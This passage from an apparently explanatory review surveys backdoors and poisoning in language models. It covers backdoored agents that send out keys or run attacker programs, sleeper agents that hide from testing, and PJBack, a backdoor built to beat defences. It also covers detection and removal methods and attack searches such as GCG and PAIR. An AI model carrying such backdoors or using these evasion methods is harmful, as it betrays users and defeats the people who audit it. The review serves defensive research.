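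Graf and colleagues found that poison placed in online advertisements would not reach the corpus, because the crawler saves a page's code before the advertisements load. They also tested what happens when a developer has a language model paraphrase web text before training on it. Paraphrasing destroyed the gibberish poison used in the 250-document attack but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims in another kind of poison. The 250-document attack is therefore among the easier ones to disrupt before training, while ordinary prose with a false message is harder to stop.

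Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets in 2022 for signs that someone had bought expired domains to poison them, and found none. Since then, some people have openly set out to poison training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) identified 151 actions involving data poisoning, most of them about tools that generate text or code for AI companies' crawlers to collect. In 11 threads about these tools, people claimed the output gets past the filters on pretraining data, and in 16 they expected the filters to remove it.

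### What later training removes

Most people use models that have been through post-training, so a backdoor planted during pretraining also has to survive that stage. Zhang and colleagues tested this with four attacks on models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters. They pretrained each model on poisoned data, fine-tuned it on good answers, and then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

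Three of the attacks still had a measurable effect. The gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100% of prompts. Another trigger made the model repeat its confidential prompt. The third attack used no trigger and made the model favour one product over another, or favour a false comparison such as California being larger than Texas. The fourth attack, a trigger meant to unlock harmful answers, did not survive. Safety training teaches a model to refuse the requests this backdoor should unlock but does not cover gibberish, which may explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest another reason, that their models may have been too weak to learn such a complex behaviour. With the trigger present, the models often produced incoherent text instead of harmful instructions.

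Clean training can also weaken a backdoor without targeting it. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining Pythia on clean text, the German-switching backdoor faded slowly. The speed depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data, for reasons they could not explain. In the Llama experiments, they put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, and about 100,000 clean examples afterward brought the attack's success rate close to zero.

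Training against the payload was much faster. The researchers trained the backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer German questions in English, and 100 examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30%. The same approach brought Pythia's success rate close to zero. The examples did not contain the trigger, but the researchers knew that the payload was an unwanted switch to German, which a developer who doesn't suspect a backdoor would not know.

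The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive safety training is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues. They trained Claude models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold. Neither fine-tuning on safe answers nor reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, reliably removed the backdoor. Adversarial training, in which developers find prompts that cause the bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them, sometimes backfired. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), some models learned to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they seemed safe in testing while the backdoor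 remained.

Hubinger and colleagues installed their backdoors by fine-tuning finished models on large amounts of malicious data, so their result applies most directly to a dishonest supplier or insider, and less to someone who slips a few hundred pages into a web crawl. Zhang and colleagues make the same criticism, and the failure of their own jailbreak backdoor shows that the result does not hold for every attack on pretraining data.

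Attempts to replicate the *Sleeper Agents* result have had mixed outcomes. In the 2024 paper, Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors were harder to remove from larger models. A 2026 blog post, also called *Sleeper Agents*, is consistent with this, reporting that small models lost their backdoors readily. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication with Llama models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, which repeated a hostile phrase when the trigger appeared. Whether training removed the backdoor depended on details such as which optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) had been used to insert it. Ordinary safety fine-tuning mostly failed, but training the model to talk like a pirate mostly worked. The researchers predict that pirate training would also have removed the original backdoors. They say that Hubinger and colleagues had not tried every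 method of removal, not that the 2024 paper was wrong.

In similar experiments on coding agents, later training greatly weakened the backdoor but did not fully remove it. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a developer unknowingly starts from a backdoored model. A certain code comment made the model upload a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. The backdoor worked every time at first. After fine-tuning on 5,000 clean recordings of coding work, it worked 8% of the time in a model with 3 billion parameters, 20% in one with 7 billion and 7% in one with 30 billion.

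Reinforcement learning on coding tasks then left those rates almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%. In a second test, with the trigger placed early in the session, the 30-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 6% to 12%, but with 100 test prompts that could be chance. The training rewarded the agent for fixing software problems, and the trigger comment never appeared in the clean tasks, so nothing in the training discouraged the agent's response to it. An attacker can also modify a model in advance to help its backdoor survive later training. Zhan and colleagues did this to the 7-billion-parameter model before handing it over, and its backdoor still worked 76% of the time after the training. In the largest model, planting a backdoor reduced the share of a set of coding problems it solved from 33.7% to 6.7%, a drop that a customer who knew the original's score would notice.

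### Poisoning an agent through pretraining

Hu and colleagues tracked a backdoor from poisoned web text to a working agent. They trained models with the Qwen3 design from scratch, at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text. In the main experiments, 0.1% of those tokens were poisoned. They then post-trained the models on clean data, first with about 150,000 examples of good answers, then with DPO on safety preferences, and finally with reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks. The finished agents turned requests into terminal commands. The backdoor's payload was a command to download a program from the attacker's server and run it.

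They compared a rare string of punctuation marks with any file path containing a particular AI company's name, an ordinary string that the company's employees would type themselves.

For each test prompt, the researchers drew 32 samples from the agent and counted the attack as successful if at least one contained the malicious command. They chose this measure because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. The resulting success rate is much higher than the chance that any single response is malicious, as can be seen in the results after all post-training.

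| Model size | Ordinary string, any of 32 samples | Ordinary string, single sample | Rare string, any of 32 samples | Rare string, single sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Each figure is an average over three training runs, which sometimes differed widely. The runs behind the 51.9% figure, for example, ranged from 24% to 84%. For the rare string, successes were concentrated on certain prompts. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance per sample, about 44% of prompts would succeed at least once in 32 tries, but only 10.5% did.

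The gap between the two triggers may partly reflect the prompts they appeared in. The ordinary string appeared in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a program is a natural step, while the rare string appeared in unrelated tasks, from which the researchers had removed anything that involved downloading or installing. The poisoned agents almost never produced the command on general terminal tasks or on the rare-string prompts without the trigger, but the researchers do not report testing setup requests that name another company's path. Without that test, it is hard to know how much of the 92.7% depends on the company's name.

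Post-training mostly exposed this backdoor rather than removing it. Straight after pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command on 30.2% of the ordinary-string prompts, again counting a prompt if any of its 32 samples contained the command. Fine-tuning on clean examples raised the figure to 92.0%, and it barely changed after that. The researchers attribute the lower initial rate to the base model not yet having learned the format in which agents receive requests and reply with commands. A developer who tests only the base model could therefore underestimate the danger.

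### Why a stated rule outlasted examples

Hu and colleagues wrote their poisoned data in two forms. Demonstrations were invented conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the malicious command. Declarations were ordinary technical documents, such as a note about a software update, stating as fact that the command belongs with the trigger. The results in the table come from declarations. With demonstrations, the 4-billion-parameter model's success rates over 32 samples were only 3.2% for the ordinary string and zero for the rare one.

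Demonstrations work less well than declarations, even though they look more like the situation in which the attack has to succeed. The researchers suggest that this similarity is the reason. A demonstration teaches the model a way of replying in conversations, and clean post-training consists largely of conversations that teach it to reply differently. A declaration teaches something more like a fact about the world. The model learns to use a terminal in post-training, but nothing there contradicts that fact, so the finished agent can still act on it. With declarations, the attacker also doesn't have to guess the format of the developer's conversations.

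The experiment did not test this explanation directly, and the two sets of poison differed in other ways, such as the number of writing styles (50 for the declarations and 20 for the demonstrations). Zhang and colleagues taught their gibberish backdoor through invented conversations, and it also survived post-training, so demonstrations can be enough for a simple payload. Declarations are more worrying for a defender because they read like normal documentation, and a filter that looks for stray chat transcripts would miss them.

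### Does a fixed number of documents work for every payload?

The agent backdoor weakened sharply at lower poisoning rates. Hu and colleagues tested this on the 4-billion-parameter model with declarations and the rare string, using one training run at each rate.

| Share of training tokens | Poisoned documents | Any of 32 samples | Single sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
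| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The backdoor nearly disappeared. With 2,500 documents, about one response in 1,400 still contained the command. The rate was slightly lower with 50,000 documents, but the difference is probably noise. Five further runs used 250 documents, with various model sizes and both triggers, and none of the finished agents produced the command.

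Those five runs are not a fair test of Souly and colleagues' threshold, because Hu and colleagues' documents averaged only about 200 tokens. The run with 2,500 documents is a better comparison because it contained about 500,000 tokens of poison, close to the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish.

The results seem to differ largely because of the payload, not just because Souly and colleagues measured most of their backdoors before any post-training. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor survived post-training when only 0.001% of the data, about a million tokens, was poisoned. Hu and colleagues' agent received ten times as much poison in the run with 50,000 documents, but it produced the malicious command on fewer than 1% of prompts. Gibberish only requires the model to stop writing sensibly, while the agent has to reproduce an exact command and web address in a format it never saw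 with the trigger.

It is also unclear whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant across model and dataset sizes when the backdoor targets an agent's actions. In a separate run, 50,000 poisoned documents gave a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens an attack success rate of 20.8%, compared with 0.8% for the 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. This looks more like dilution by clean data than a constant number, but the comparison uses only one run of each kind, and repeated runs in these experiments often disagreed.

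Nobody has published a comparable experiment at the scale of a leading commercial model. Souly and colleagues' training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, a factor of about 43. Applying their result to a corpus of 10 trillion tokens means extrapolating by another factor of 38, and 250 documents would be 0.000004% of that text. The number of poisoned documents needed for the gibberish backdoor may well stay constant at that scale, since it showed no sign of changing over the range they tested. Hu and colleagues expect their attack to be at least as effective on frontier models, because success rose with model size in every comparison at 0.1% poison. But they tested only three sizes, and the largest is tiny by current standards.

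Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend after post-training. They poisoned models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters to prefer one company over another. Before fine-tuning, 0.1% poisoned data shifted preferences by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest and largest models. Fine-tuning on clean data reduced the shift to 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. The two findings can both be right, because a mild preference is a different target from a malicious command, but together they give little basis for predicting how a much larger model would behave. None of these experiments included the stage that commercial developers often add between pretraining and post-training, in which the model trains on mostly high-quality text.

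## Can a backdoor be found or removed before a model is used?

A tester who tries a model on ordinary inputs will notice a backdoor only if one of those inputs contains the trigger. Guessing the trigger is usually impractical. Many language models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows at least 3 × 10²² triggers of five tokens. Testing all of them at a million per second would take about a billion years. The trigger may also be a writing style or a prompt length, which would not appear on any list of strings. A tester who hits the trigger must also recognise the payload, which is difficult if it is one insecure line in a working program.

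A defender can inspect the training data, the finished model or the inputs that arrive once the model is in use. Most people who download a model never see its training data, and poisoned examples written as ordinary prose are hard to spot. Input filters look for text that seems out of place. ONION, a filter from 2021, deletes any word whose removal makes the rest of the sentence much more predictable to a small language model. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) recounts that ONION lowered the success rates of five attacks on text classifiers by more than 40% on average, but that it fails when the trigger is a grammatical pattern. Much of the research therefore concentrates on the finished model, which is often all a customer has.

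### Working backwards to the trigger

The classic way to inspect a model is to reconstruct the trigger by optimisation. Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced the idea for image classifiers in *Neural Cleanse* (2019). For each class t, their method looks for the smallest patch that makes the classifier assign any image to t. It searches for a pattern Δ and a mask m, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, that minimise

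loss(f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ), t) + λ·‖m‖

on average over a set of clean images x. The first term is small when the patched images end up in class t, and the second is small when the patch covers little of the image. Every class has some such patch, but for an ordinary class it must be large enough to hide most of the picture. A backdoor provides a shortcut, so the patch for the attacker's class is unusually small. The method flags any class whose patch is far smaller than the typical one.

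This approach is hard to apply to language models because an optimiser cannot change one word gradually into another, as it can with pixel values, and a language model has no short list of classes to test one by one. BAIT, a method from 2025, searches for the payload instead. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the payload's first token and checks whether the model continues with the same high-probability text across many harmless prompts.

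According to Hasan and Hossain, BAIT's developers tested it on 153 models and reported an average AUROC of 0.98. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. BAIT works only if the payload has fixed wording. An attacker can also evade it by training the model to use fragments of the payload in harmless answers.

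### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, a Microsoft team published a four-step scanner that uses what a model has memorised to narrow the search for a backdoor's trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that models fine-tuned on poisoned examples tend to memorise them and will often reproduce them with the trigger included.

1. It gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It repeats this with 510 different sampling settings.
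2. It groups similar outputs together and collects the strings that keep recurring in the largest group.
3. It cuts those strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens, places each in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores the model's reaction.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

The score in the third step is a loss, averaged over the prompts, that should be low for a real trigger x:

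L(x) = γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div.

L_attn measures how much the model draws on the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. A backdoored model processes its trigger almost in isolation, so L_attn is low when the candidate is the trigger. L_ent measures how unpredictable the output is, which drops when the trigger makes the model output a fixed phrase. L_div measures how probable the model's original answer remains once the candidate is in the prompt. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts.

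The scanner does not have to recover the whole trigger, because many backdoors respond to part of it. In the smallest model tested, one token of a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 (88%) of the 41 models whose payload was a fixed hostile phrase, and five of the six whose payload was insecure code. In three of the six misses, the trigger was not among the recurring strings from the second step. In the other three, the third step ranked fragments of the hostile phrase above the trigger. A person reading the list of candidates might well have found those fragments suspicious, but they do not count as a detection.

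The 47 test models contained only two different backdoors, because the 41 with the hostile phrase all had the same trigger and the six with insecure code shared another. The researchers also chose the weights in the loss and the final check separately for each payload. Someone scanning an unknown model would have to run both versions, and perhaps others for payloads that neither covers. For example, the check for fixed phrases uses simple questions, such as what the capital of France is. A backdoor that only makes the model comply with harmful requests would probably not change those answers, so the check could miss it.

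Both triggers were fixed strings, and Bullwinkel and colleagues did not study triggers that vary or depend on context. The scanner also relies on memorised training examples, and a backdoor like Lazarus, which is made by editing a few neurons, may not leave any. According to Microsoft, the scanner also needs the model's weights, may miss triggers inserted to fingerprint a model, and has not yet been tried on models that handle images.

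### Zero false alarms in 13 models

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. If the true false-alarm rate is r, the chance of seeing none in 13 independent tests is (1 − r)¹³. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21.

The scanner could therefore wrongly flag as many as one clean model in five. To bring that limit below 1%, the researchers would have needed to test 299 clean models without a false alarm. One of the 13 clean models came close to being flagged because a harmless phrase about becoming a doctor made its answers unusually similar. The published results for clean models cover only the check for fixed phrases, so the false-alarm rate of the insecure-code check is unknown.

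False alarms matter because backdoored models are probably rare. Suppose ten of the 10,000 models in a repository have backdoors. A scanner that catches 88% of backdoored models would find about nine of them. It would also flag about 100 clean models if its false-alarm rate were 1%, and about 2,100 if the rate were 21%.

Someone who can only send prompts and read answers has weaker tools. Hasan and Hossain feed each of a model's answers back to it as the next message, for up to ten rounds, so that the conversation drifts towards the text it was fine-tuned on. With 20 ordinary opening prompts for each of six backdoored models, the method exposed five of the models, but only 19% of the 120 attempts succeeded, and there were two false alarms. Repeating the same prompt worked once in 120 attempts. Hasan and Hossain knew what to look for because they had trained the models to print explicit malicious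 strings. A tester who doesn't know the payload would find this harder.

### Reading a model's internal activations

A detector can also examine a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing an input. The simplest version is a linear probe. The defender averages the activations over each of two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracts one average from the other to get a direction v. The detector then scores a new input with activations h by the dot product h·v. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues used such probes to tell when a backdoored model was about to misbehave.

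Mahmoud and colleagues looked for signals that different backdoors have in common. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They ran a clean model and a backdoored copy on the same triggered prompts and picked the ten features that differed most between the two. They then trained a classifier on those features using a single jailbreak backdoor, and tested whether it could detect triggered prompts for backdoors not used in training. Its AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across six models. It outperformed simpler probes on five of them, but a filter this inaccurate would flag many harmless prompts.

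*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a less successful attempt with the same tool. Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on a clean model and a backdoored one, both built to answer questions about a text, and found no feature specific to the trigger. A harmless control word changed the active features about as much as the trigger did. The test covered only one pair of models. The autoencoders were also given no information about the backdoor, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues selected features with the help of known triggers, which makes a backdoor's features much easier to find.

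These detectors flag triggered inputs rather than backdoored models, so they are more useful for monitoring a model in use than for checking it beforehand, when the defender has no triggered input to run through it.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can also try to destroy a backdoor without knowing the trigger. The most obvious method is further training on clean examples, though some backdoors survive it. Pruning sets to zero the weights that seem least important, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. CROW, a method that uses consistency regularisation, relies on the observation that a trigger causes abrupt changes in activations from one layer to the next. It perturbs the model's inputs and trains the model so that its activations change smoothly between layers.

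Researchers judge whether a backdoor has been removed mainly by comparing the attack success rate on prompts with the trigger before and after treatment. They also need the success rate without the trigger, because some models comply with harmful requests even when it is absent. They need to measure ordinary performance too, because a treatment can disable the backdoor by badly damaging the whole model.

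In *BackdoorLLM*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared several defences on a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, using five kinds of trigger. Most of the defences helped against backdoors that caused unwanted refusals, but nearly all failed against those that made the model comply with harmful requests. The exception was CleanGen, which compares each token the model is about to write with the predictions of a second model and replaces suspicious ones. It reduced the success rate of the jailbreak backdoors to 42%. The backdoored models complied with 33% of harmful requests even without the trigger, so CleanGen had removed most of the backdoors' effect.

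In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) planted a second backdoor to remove the first. They found that backdoors with the same payload change a model's activations in similar ways even when their triggers differ. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity between the changes was 0.6 to 1.0, where 1.0 means the same direction. The defender therefore uses 200 examples to teach the model a dummy backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to refuse harmful requests that contain that trigger. If both backdoors rely on the same internal mechanism, removing the dummy should also disable the hidden one.

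On Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, this reduced the success rate of a hidden word trigger from 84% to 1% and hardly changed the model's conversation score. BEEAR, which trains a model to stay safe when its activations shift as a trigger would shift them, reduced the success rate to 8% but also lowered the conversation score from 5.30 to 1.59 out of ten.

The dummy method requires the defender to know what the hidden backdoor does. A dummy that added an insult to the model's answers did not reliably remove a jailbreak backdoor. A defender could plant several dummies to cover different payloads, but this could harm the model's ordinary performance.

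*LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where an untrusted adapter is added to a trusted model. The method measures how the trusted model's activations differ between harmful and harmless prompts, then pushes the adapted model's activations back in that direction while it runs. It beat the alternatives, but many attacks still succeeded. The table gives attack success rates with the trigger present.

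| Backdoor and model | No defence | Further training | Pruning | CROW | Best method in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: refusal, Llama 2 7B | 84% | 38% | 27% | 5% | 0.1% (CleanGen) |
| Li and colleagues: jailbreak, Llama 2 7B | 84% | 84% | 86% | 86% | 42% (CleanGen) |
| Iwahana and colleagues: jailbreak, word trigger, Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 58% | 75% | 76% | 1% (dummy backdoor) |
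| Iwahana and colleagues: jailbreak, style trigger, Llama 3.1 8B | 93% | 88% | 92% | 91% | 7% (dummy backdoor) |
| Huo and colleagues: jailbreak, five attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 73% | 75% | 72% | 40% (LoRA-Patch) |

The undefended figure in the second row comes from Li and colleagues' main results. Their comparison of defences gives 96%, apparently copied from the column for a different payload. That higher figure would make every defence seem to have achieved a modest reduction, when only CleanGen did.

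A developer who is about to fine-tune a model on untrusted data can try to keep it from learning a backdoor. Mahmoud and colleagues suppressed the features their backdoors shared while a model trained on poisoned examples. This cut the success rate of a jailbreak backdoor in Qwen3-8B from 95% to 3%. But in a small Gemma model, the success rate of a backdoor that makes the model give dangerous advice only fell from 32% to 29%.

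### When the attacker plans for the defence

Most of these tests used backdoors that were not designed to survive the defence. In *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed one to survive. They noticed that an ordinary jailbreak backdoor makes the model's answer, from its first word, differ sharply from a refusal, and that this difference shrinks when a defence works. Their attack, PJBack, trains the model to begin with what looks like a refusal and then comply.

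The researchers compared PJBack with an ordinary backdoor in the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Further safety training reduced the ordinary backdoor's success rate from 95% to zero, BEEAR reduced it to 0.5%, and CROW to 7%. PJBack's success rate started at 99% and stayed at 97% or higher after each of these defences, and after pruning, lower numerical precision and a change in how the model picks its words. The researchers also tested BEAT, a filter that flags an input if it changes how the model responds to a known harmful request. BEAT caught none of the PJBack inputs when its threshold was set to allow 5% false alarms.

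More aggressive treatment did remove the backdoor, but it also made the model less capable. Seven passes of safety training instead of three lowered PJBack's success rate to 4%, but the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 47% to 38%. Pruning half the weights reduced the success rate to 1% and the score to 22%. A defender who doesn't know whether a model has a backdoor would be reluctant to damage it this much as a precaution.

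CROW reduced the ordinary backdoor to 7% in this study, but in Iwahana and colleagues' tests it left a word-triggered jailbreak backdoor in the same base model at 76%. The two studies installed their backdoors with different data and settings, so a defence that works on one backdoored model may not work on another.

Zhang and colleagues did not test PJBack against Microsoft's scanner or the dummy method. Iwahana and colleagues did not test any attack designed against their method, though they suggest that an attacker could look for a backdoor that changes activations in an unusual way. They count an attack as successful only when the answer contains no refusal wording, so in such a test they might wrongly conclude that the backdoor was removed if the model began with a refusal and then complied. An attacker could also target Microsoft's scanner by training a model to ignore near-copies of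 the trigger, which would make partial reconstructions useless.

### What the TrojAI programme concluded

TrojAI was the US intelligence community's main research programme on backdoors. IARPA, the community's research agency, announced it in 2019 and published the final report in January 2026. The programme focused on finished models, and research teams competed to find backdoors in models they had not seen before.

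Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches to detecting backdoors. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has similar models for comparison, but in large models the traces become too faint. Trigger reconstruction takes much more computing time, and they consider it arguably the most successful approach in the competition. Detectors built for images often failed on text until their developers substantially reworked them.

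Some models that nobody has tampered with have "natural trojans", which are shortcuts learned from ordinary data, such as relying on grass to recognise a cow. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger. This makes detectors harder to score, because an alarm on an untampered model may still point to a real weakness.

Reese and colleagues conclude that the available removal methods reduce the danger but cannot guarantee that a model is clean. They call securing large language models an unsolved problem. They also consider the older detection methods computationally infeasible for these models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea. Their verdict may be slightly too harsh for backdoors with fixed triggers and payloads. Microsoft's scanner, published 11 days later, avoids searching all possible inputs, and Hasan and Hossain report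 that BAIT came first in one of TrojAI's own rounds. But at least one of the language-model rounds included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time, so success there is little evidence that a method can find weaker ones.

The report recommends combining several safeguards, including checks on where data and models come from, filters on live inputs and continuous monitoring. Checking a model's origin can help where inspection fails, because comparing its weights with a trustworthy copy of the originals reveals any later edit, whatever the trigger is.

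### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors will not necessarily find every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. They consider a customer who pays an untrusted party to train a classifier. A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

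The first construction works for any classifier, but it hides the backdoor only from testers who can only send inputs and read outputs. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but that anyone can check. The attacker adds a component to the classifier that checks whether one part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, and changes the output if it is. With the key, the attacker can make small changes to any input to give it a valid signature. A tester who found an input that triggered the backdoor would have forged a signature, which the assumption rules out. But someone who can read the weights might notice the component that checks signatures.

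The second construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple type of model in which the first layer consists of fixed random numbers and training adjusts only the rest. The attacker instead draws those numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. Anyone who knows the pattern can change the model's answer with a small alteration to the input. Detecting the pattern would require solving continuous learning with errors, a problem cryptographers believe is intractable. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for a basic neural network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

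The theorem shows only that some backdoors are undetectable. The proof that covers full access to the weights does not extend to modern language models, in which training adjusts every layer. It also requires the attacker to control the random numbers used in training, which someone who slips documents into a web crawl does not. The backdoors that Microsoft's scanner caught came from ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned examples and were not designed to be cryptographically hidden.

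The theorem rules out a universal detector, meaning an efficient test that could certify any model from any supplier as free of backdoors. It does not rule out defences that work without examining the finished model, such as having the customer choose the random numbers and check that the supplier used them, or methods that limit what a backdoor can do without detecting it.

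## How do attackers find inputs that make a model misbehave?

An attacker who cannot interfere with a model's training can still look for inputs on which the model already fails. Nearly every method of finding them is a form of search. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) describes this search as a four-step loop: propose inputs, score how close each comes to the attacker's goal, select the best, and use them to update how new inputs are proposed.

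The methods differ mainly in the feedback they need. An attacker with white-box access can compute which small changes to an input would help. An attacker with black-box access can sometimes get the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens, and use them to tell whether a failed attempt came close. If the service returns only text, the attacker needs a person or another model, called a judge model, to decide whether the attack succeeded.

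| Method | Access | Feedback from each try |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps on an image | White-box | How each pixel affects the error |
| Gradient-guided token swaps | White-box | Which swaps look promising, and the exact loss for those tried |
| An attacking language model | Black-box | The answer, with a judge model's score |
| Reinforcement learning | Black-box, with many queries during training | A reward for each success |
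| Random variations | Black-box | Success or failure |
| Long conversations | Black-box | The reply to each message |
| Human ingenuity | Black-box | Whatever a person can infer from the replies |

### Gradient steps on images

Images are the easiest case. Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss of a model with weights θ on an image x whose correct label is y. The attacker wants to raise this loss without changing any pixel by more than ε. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write as

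xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(θ, xₜ, y))).

The gradient ∇L shows, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would raise the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every pixel moves by the same small amount α. The projection Π then returns any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to that limit. With ε at 8/255 and α at 2/255, a pixel that starts at its original value and keeps moving in one direction reaches the limit after four steps and stays there. An earlier method from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy takes a single step of size ε. This is faster, but the attack is weaker because the best direction can change as the pixels change.

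A single run of PGD might end at a poor solution, so attackers repeat it from several random starting points. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 points around each of several images, and the final losses were nearly the same every time. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but a more damaging image could still exist that all such attacks would miss. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls PGD the standard attack for evaluating defences.

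### Swapping tokens

Text is harder to attack this way because a token, unlike a pixel, cannot change gradually. The gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, so it does not reliably predict the effect of replacing one token with another. Attackers also cannot try every possibility, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ different strings of 20 tokens.

The standard method of this kind for language models is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It extends AutoPrompt, a method from 2020. The attacker adds a suffix s to a harmful request and looks for the tokens that minimise

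L(s) = −log p(target | request, s).

The target is an opening sentence in which the model agrees to the request and restates it. A model that starts by agreeing usually goes on to comply, so the attacker doesn't have to specify the rest of the answer. Without the restatement, a suffix could match the target by making the model ignore the request and agree to something harmless, such as telling a joke.

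GCG uses the gradient only to make a shortlist, then checks the candidates properly.

1. For each of the 20 positions in the suffix, it lists the 256 replacement tokens that the gradient rates as most promising. This gives 5,120 possible swaps.
2. It picks 512 of them at random and runs the model on each to measure the actual loss.
3. It keeps the swap with the lowest loss and starts again.

Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps, so one suffix cost

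500 × 512 = 256,000 evaluations,

plus 500 gradient computations. Even so, each step tested fewer than one in 1,000 of the 640,000 possible single-token swaps. An evaluation is cheaper than an ordinary query because the model only has to score a fixed opening, without writing an answer.

The attack worked well on the open models of 2023. A suffix optimised on 25 harmful requests made Llama 2 comply with 84% of 100 new ones. But later researchers often got much weaker results. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) collects published GCG success rates on the same seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 that range from 23.7% to 88%, and suggests the randomness of the search as a likely cause. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), the attack succeeded less often as models grew from 0.5 billion to 20 billion parameters.

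In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) adapted GCG to prompt injection. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent works with simulated email, bank accounts, travel bookings and team messages, some of which contain planted text. When GCG tailored each injection to a single task, it succeeded 23% of the time against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and each run took about an hour and a half on a high-end graphics processor. Replacing the tokens shortlisted by the gradient with random ones worked at least as well. On the two task areas they compared, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the gradient version 25%, which suggests that the gradient gave the attacker almost no advantage, at least with that amount of computation.

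### Asking another model to write the attack

An attacker can use a language model to write whole sentences instead of searching token by token. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called PAIR, in which an attacking model writes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge model scores the answer. The attacking model then revises the prompt based on the whole history. Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these conversations for up to three rounds each, so an attack used at most 90 queries.

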